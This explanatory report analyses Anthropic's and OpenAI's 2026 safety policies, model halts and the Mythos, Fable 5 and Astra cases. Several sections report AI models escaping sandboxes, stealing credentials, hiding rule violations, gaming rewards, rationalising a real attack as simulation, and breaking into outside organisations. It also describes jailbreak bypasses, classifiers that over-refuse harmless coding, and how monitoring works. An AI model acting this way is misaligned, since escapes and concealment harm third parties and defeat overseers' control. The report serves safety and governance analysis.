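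But Anthropic does not have to finish a Risk Report before releasing a model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks, which may be part of the system card. For an internal model, it must publish this discussion within 30 days of determining that the model poses significant additional risks. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before the public learned anything about it.

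The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a safety researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require such reviews but that it was already running trials of them.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see almost the whole report and may publish their disagreements. However, they receive it within a week of its going to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Ordinarily, the executives will already have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier and may later require this.

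### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. It hopes public deadlines will push teams to finish work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. It may change the goals but says it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them.

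One goal was an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. In February 2026, the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded the result itself, but anyone can compare it with the wording and date of the original goal.

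Anthropic had also set a much easier goal, promising to launch "moonshot" research projects on security. It counted this as done on 2 April because it had chosen two projects and begun work, and then set more detailed goals for the projects. The October version of the Roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

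Anthropic must report any goal it misses but does not have to delay a model because of it, so the only possible consequence for the company is embarrassment.

### Who decides now

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the "ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer must still approve the relevant decisions, including releases, but no finding in a Risk Report requires the officer to withhold approval. The two executives no longer have to inform the board and the Trust before a release, but must do so "promptly" after approving a Risk Report.

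The board and the Trust did gain one substantial power. Both must approve a Risk Report if a "marginal risk analysis" played a major role in a decision to go ahead. A marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A veto is sensible here because a company in a race will be tempted to rely on that argument. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

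In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, though the Trust still cannot stop an ordinary release. The Trust now receives regular briefings and writes a closing commentary for the annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026).

### Four revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in less than five months. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, the company added that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. The text now reads that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, since it was already free to pause. The addition gives outsiders little further assurance because it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

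The changes to the definition of "highly capable" matter more, because both remaining promises to delay depend on it. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified the rate of progress. Under version 3.4, dated 8 July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

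Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the actual speed both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research.

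Because of that second comparison, AI tools that merely stop progress from slowing do not count. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, because two years of threefold growth also multiply to ninefold, yet the observed rate has not risen. Anthropic argues that the trend might then simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The reasoning is consistent, but it means that AI could account for half the speed of progress without creating any duty to delay, unless the models could also replace the research staff. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

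Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached it by significantly helping an expert-backed team to cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a weapon without recruiting such a specialist. The harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but significant help no longer counts if it falls short of replacing a specialist.

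Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who see its full Risk Reports. At first, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them, which would let staff object if the public version hid too much. Since July, Anthropic has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It said that the company was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. In return, it now discloses each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason.

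### Why Anthropic no longer promised to stop alone

Anthropic credits the earlier versions of the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards, through the ASL-3 rule, and with encouraging other companies to adopt similar frameworks. But it says other parts of the plan failed.

One problem was that the thresholds were vaguer than expected. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

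This explains why the thresholds did not persuade governments or other companies to act, as Anthropic had hoped they would. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own promise, because the company had already dealt with an ambiguous result by giving Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards, by its own account "at reasonable costs".

Anthropic also argues that a single company may be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cites the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest security level in RAND's framework, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. If a company promises to wait for a safeguard that cannot be built, it must stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

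The argument has some force, but SL5 is not an ideal example. Anthropic itself recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, one level lower, even for models that automate AI research, and SL4 could be achievable even though SL5 is impossible.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment mainly because it feared that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It had expected governments to step in as the dangers became clear, but found that they had come to favour competitiveness and growth. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety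 restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who welcomed an end to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how much that company would reduce risk by continuing. For example, three developers might each add a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 3 per cent together. If one stops, the total falls to 2 per cent. If it continues, and its research and example halve the risk from all three, the total falls to 1.5 per cent, so continuing is safer. If they reduce the risk by only a fifth, the total is 2.4 per cent, so stopping is safer. The two choices are equally safe when the reduction is one third. Anthropic gives no estimate of this kind, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that its progress speeds up its rivals.

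### The case against the change

Critics objected to the timing, because the rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic warned that the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold alone would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had written part of the required case about misaligned goals. The real obstacle was the ASL-4 requirements for more dangerous models, and Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". No evidence has emerged that version 2.2 was blocking a particular model in February. But Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to become hard to keep, and pause commitments are meant to bind developers in that situation.

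A critic had predicted something similar at least a year earlier, arguing that the policy did not strictly require a pause. The critic thought Anthropic would probably not pause to wait for sufficient safeguards, at least if powerful AI arrived as soon as Dario Amodei, the chief executive, expected. To the critic, many employees seemed to expect more caution from the company than was plausible. The critic did not think that much caution would be wise, given the competition, but objected that Anthropic let people count on a pause it was unlikely to make.

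The forecast was right about the promise, but Anthropic's conduct under version 2 never tested it, because the company is not known to have had a model that needed safeguards it could not provide. In November 2026 Anthropic did delay its next frontier model for six weeks to work on new protections, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. By then the policy left most such decisions to the company's judgement.

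The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that trust and coordination between developers and governments would now be harder, but thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep them. The blogger also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, had argued for the change and now thought such specific commitments had been a mistake.

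In a companion post on the details, thezvi objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one, and concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. This is nearly right about withholding models, since only the two promises in the appendix remain, but it overlooks how much the company must now disclose and the veto over marginal risk arguments.

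GovAI, a research group on AI governance, narrowly supported Anthropic's decision in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judging that being honest about constraints was better than leaving commitments in place that the company would not follow. That holds if Anthropic was certain to abandon the old promise under pressure, but if there was a fair chance that it would have kept the promise, the withdrawal also gave up a possible pause. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other companies reacted.

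### Whether an amendment can be a breach

Version 2 allowed the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic skipped either step. Anthropic therefore did not breach the policy by replacing it. If every amendment counted as a breach, companies could not correct mistakes, such as a test that measures the wrong thing, and they would have good reason to promise as little as possible.

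But calling the rewrite simply a lawful change ignores why Anthropic published the promise, which was to lead employees, competitors and governments to expect certain behaviour. Only the person who receives an ordinary promise can release the person who made it, whereas Anthropic kept the power to release itself and used it. If there were nothing more to such commitments, a developer's promise to withhold a model would last only until the developer published a new policy. The same would be true of OpenAI and Google, which can also rewrite their frameworks.

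Anthropic's pause commitment is better described as withdrawn than as kept or broken. Anthropic did not violate its rules, but it took back an assurance that it had encouraged others to rely on. It should get credit for doing so openly and before any known model depended on the outcome. It should also accept that outsiders now have less reason to believe its remaining promises, including the two in the appendix. Releases after 24 February 2026 have to be judged against the weaker text.

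Anthropic's board cannot amend the promise the company made at the Seoul summit. Signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic has explained itself at length. Even so, a policy that lets the company go ahead because a competitor is careless is hard to reconcile with a promise to withhold any model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.

Other developers could make their promises harder to withdraw by requiring several months' notice before a weaker rule takes effect, applying the old rule to any model already in training, or letting an independent body vote on changes instead of only consulting it. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. With six months' notice, version 2.2 would have applied to Anthropic's releases until late August 2026.

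## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's halts under the new policy

Six weeks after it gave up its commitment to pause, Anthropic withheld the most capable model it had trained from the public. On 7 April 2026 it published a system card for the model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected organisations. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without putting that model on general sale. Later that year it also interrupted some of its testing and training and delayed starting work on its next model.

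### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, reports that the model solved every task in Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions. It also reports a score of 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. The model's ability to exploit widely used software is better evidence of its skill than its perfect Cybench score, which mostly means that the test has become too easy.

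Finding such a flaw lets a defender repair it or an attacker break in. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, although it links the programme to a later model.

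Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Neither version 2.2 nor version 3 of the policy had a threshold for cyberattacks. By the standard applied to the earlier cases, the decision was voluntary caution rather than a kept commitment.

It is less clear who decided to restrict the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final word on the favourable risk assessment, in which catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but it attributes that decision only to "we" and does not mention any role for the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

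Staff had been using the model for some time by then. Early training results had worried Anthropic enough that it held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. *Overview* reports that early versions broke out of closed test environments, stole login credentials and covered up rule violations. Anthropic acknowledges that it found problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally.

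The public assessment came 42 days after internal use began. *Overview* does not discuss the delay, but the online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that it broke the policy, which requires a discussion of the risks when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Whether it did depends largely on what counts as a release and when the launch partners got access. The card is inconsistent about whether there was a release, describing the model in one place as released to a few partners and in another as not released. If partners were using it well before 7 April, the post's argument is good. Any breach would still be a failure to publish, because the rule did not require Anthropic to hold the model back.

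### What Anthropic concluded about the risks

Anthropic rated four dangers in April and again in its Risk Report of 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second document, notes that two of the ratings got worse:

| Danger | Mythos Preview, April | Risk Report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, after a retroactive change |
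| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |
| Misaligned models | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Low |
| Automated research | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Low, with less confidence than before |

Anthropic based its April rating for new weapons partly on a trial in which biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the risk would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone.

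Anthropic also admitted that the model had crossed the threshold on "a very literal reading", as had many others, because the wording required only that a model significantly help a team with expert backing. The company said it would probably rewrite the threshold, and did so on 26 May, two weeks before its next big launch. It had also changed its policy shortly before a launch in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. This time it had announced its intention beforehand, and the new wording was close to what its testers had been measuring.

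Anthropic made the retroactive change for known weapons because of a gap in the coverage of its bioweapons classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. It began in the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and that release counted as a kept commitment only if the safeguards met the required standard. It is now more doubtful that they did, though this depends on whether the standard covered contractors' conversations. The decision-makers could not have weighed the gap at the time because nobody had noticed it.

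Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than any model the company had released. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but that alone is not evidence of caution, since developers build many models they never intend to sell.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released a stronger model than Mythos Preview, in two forms. According to their system card, Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

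Better safeguards let Anthropic offer the public a model with even greater underlying ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. Fable 5's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests about cybersecurity, along with many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it larger than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only fairly harmless material, but ordinary programmers get more refusals.

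Three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off both models. On 12 June the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June.

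The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

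If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to reduce danger, because other models already posed most of the same dangers. But the government could stop a model over Anthropic's objection, which no outside body can do under the company's own policy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

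Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass must be to justify such an order. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model while it works on them.

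### The summer halts in testing and training

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff went through 141,000 runs. On 30 July the company announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest break-in dating from April. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

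The models had been running without cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The prompts told the models they had no internet access. In one case Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

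Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company responded by halting external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. The paper gives no start date, but if the halts began no earlier than the review of 23 July, they lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic resumed external testing after asking its partners to use a sealed environment that they check before every evaluation, prompts that state which targets are allowed, and live monitoring that can end a run. It resumed internal testing with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape.

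For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the practice tasks on which developers train a model by reward. Most had resumed by the end of August. Some had to wait for human review, and others for an improved classifier.

Anthropic had reason to suspect the training tasks as well as the test environment, because a model that can earn its reward by cheating may learn to do whatever gets a high score. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment supports the pause, but it doesn't prove that faulty tasks caused the real break-ins, and Anthropic doesn't claim they were the only cause.

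Two earlier interruptions did not follow a public incident of this kind. In February Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main RL environments for about a month because staff were producing new environments faster than they could check them. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. These decisions suggest that safety staff could slow the company's work without a formal threshold, although Anthropic described the decisions publicly only months later.

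### The six-week delay to the next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the quality of alignment. Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

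Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued.

Some headlines described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Anthropic had separately put off the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains. The company did not attach a date to that decision. The main halts compare as follows:

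| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Anthropic; no person named | No end date | None published |
| All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a bypass | The US government; Anthropic extended the order to all users | 18 days of controls | An end to the controls |
| External cyber evaluations | The break-ins | Anthropic; no person named | Over by 31 August | Safer practices at outside testers |
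| Higher-risk RL environments | The break-ins | Anthropic; no person named | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier; manual review for some |
| Pretraining of the next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| General release of some frontier models | Weak protection against misuse | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | No end date | Better detection and prevention of misuse |

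Amodei also announced a trial waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24 hours Mythos Preview received.

### Whether discretion made Anthropic more careful

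The events of 2026 give some support to the view that Anthropic can be more careful without a binding rule. Rules written in advance cover the dangers expected at the time, and version 2.2 did not cover hacking, the most urgent danger in 2026. It therefore would not have restricted sales of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Nor would it have required the RL freeze in April, or a delay to pretraining merely because the company wanted a higher standard.

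But Anthropic was always free to do more than version 2.2 required. It could have restricted Mythos Preview under that policy and kept the pause commitment for other dangers. The halts are evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to be careful, but not that withdrawing the commitment helped.

The old rule on AI research might have been stricter, because under version 2.2, doubt counted against a model. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was below the equivalent threshold in version 3, but was less sure than it had been about any earlier model. Nobody outside the company knows whether that level of confidence would have satisfied the old test. If it had not, the model would have needed at least ASL-4 security.

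The other reading is that the company can end this kind of caution whenever it chooses. The public learned of the halt in external evaluations and of its end from the same post, so nobody outside the company could have objected to an early restart. For pretraining, Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That leaves the judgement to Anthropic, and the reports of his essay give no measure outsiders could use to check it. The conditions for the RL environments were more concrete, because whether a classifier is running has a definite answer.

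The pressure to resume will be strong. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that holding back launches had led to "costly delays". Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

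The same article reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that rate, even a year with six idle weeks would bring as much progress in its 46 working weeks as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay gives the safety teams more time, but development would still be faster than it was a year earlier.

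METR's estimate is also close to the doubling in speed that can help trigger Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay. It does not show that the company has crossed that threshold, because METR compared the company's pace with a year earlier, while the policy uses an older baseline. Crossing the threshold would not be enough by itself, because both promises also depend on evidence about competitors. A lead of a few months would hardly satisfy the promise that applies when no rival is close.

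*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and proposes legislation. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would lengthen the waiting period to between 60 and 90 days. The first proposal is close to the rule Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would bind every developer, which is consistent with the company's complaint that it could not keep such a rule alone. That complaint does not explain why Anthropic could not publish, before January, a list of the safeguards that must be ready before pretraining begins.

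## OpenAI's Astra and the commitment to halt at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's commitment to pause remained in place after Anthropic withdrew its own. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, required it to stop developing a model that reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached that threshold, and it began releasing Astra within four weeks. Whether OpenAI kept the commitment depends on when Astra reached the threshold and on what counts as a halt.

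### What the framework requires at Critical

OpenAI separates the two levels by the kind of danger. A High model makes existing threats significantly worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two tests:

- With suitable tools but no human help, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one with extra defences.
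- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

If a model meets either test, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Both rules apply before release because a Critical model could do harm from inside the company. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems such a model might hack.

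The halt could be shorter than it sounds, because it ends once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. Only the separate rule requires the company to have working safeguards. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not published any Critical standard. The sample safeguards and the security controls in the framework's appendix are all for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed in a separate document on its legal duties that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

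### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

The first halt of the summer followed a security incident and was not triggered by this clause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the incident centred on its hardest problems. OpenAI later dated the attack to 11–13 July and traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

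OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its monitoring had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the weak point was testing models internally without those safeguards.

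Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, states that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened the training environments, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

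OpenAI's announcements do not give exact dates for the two-week pause. If it began on the day OpenAI traced the attack, it ended on 3 August, before the company reached any finding on Astra.

The framework probably did not require this pause. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must have safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but the framework does not specify whether a test with hundreds of agents counts as deployment. The two-week pause therefore looks like voluntary caution, as Anthropic's halts that summer were. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic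 disclosed that it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning.

### The finding on Astra

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), adding that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

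OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption and stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. According to the article, this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

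Some press reports went further than OpenAI did. Fortune reported on 18 August that the company had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, the level at which its framework committed it to pause. OpenAI wrote in a post that day only of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The difference matters because the commitment to halt applies only to a model that has reached the threshold.

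OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began the release two days later. Some of the measures that summer followed from the incident and others from the threshold:

| What stopped | Reason | Dates | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using tools with internet access in research clusters | The Hugging Face incident | From immediately after the incident | Review of each kind of work under new controls |
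| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | The incident | Two weeks in July or August | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | The incident and the evidence on Astra | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Astra work that fell short of the stricter controls | The possible Critical capability | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Moving the work to compliant environments |
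| Some smaller experimental training runs | No separate reason given | Still on hold on 1 September | No condition published |

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but in September the company linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. Only steps OpenAI took because of the threshold are evidence about its Critical commitment.

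### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's main evidence came from long trials in which Astra tried to break into real software. Experts supervised the trials for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

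The standard benchmarks were less informative. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model assessed as High, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

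Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular was more cautious about the hardest targets. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven most difficult challenges.

OpenAI's description of Astra fits the first of the two tests for Critical. But one browser and one operating system are few examples for a test that requires success against "many" critical systems, and Irregular's result is evidence that Astra doesn't meet it. OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still some distance from the threshold, and it deserves credit for not doing so. By then, however, the designation had few consequences for OpenAI, because it declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement.

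### The safeguards OpenAI relied on

OpenAI had to protect against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions by Astra itself. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. In the system card's jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat those earlier models, so OpenAI expected them to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data, to test whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers. The figures leave out the separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in the public product.

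OpenAI also restricted the publicly released version of the model to defensive tasks such as secure code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to more advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to trusted users through its Daybreak programme. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

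Monitoring was the main check on Astra's own actions. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. Those systems examine the model's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

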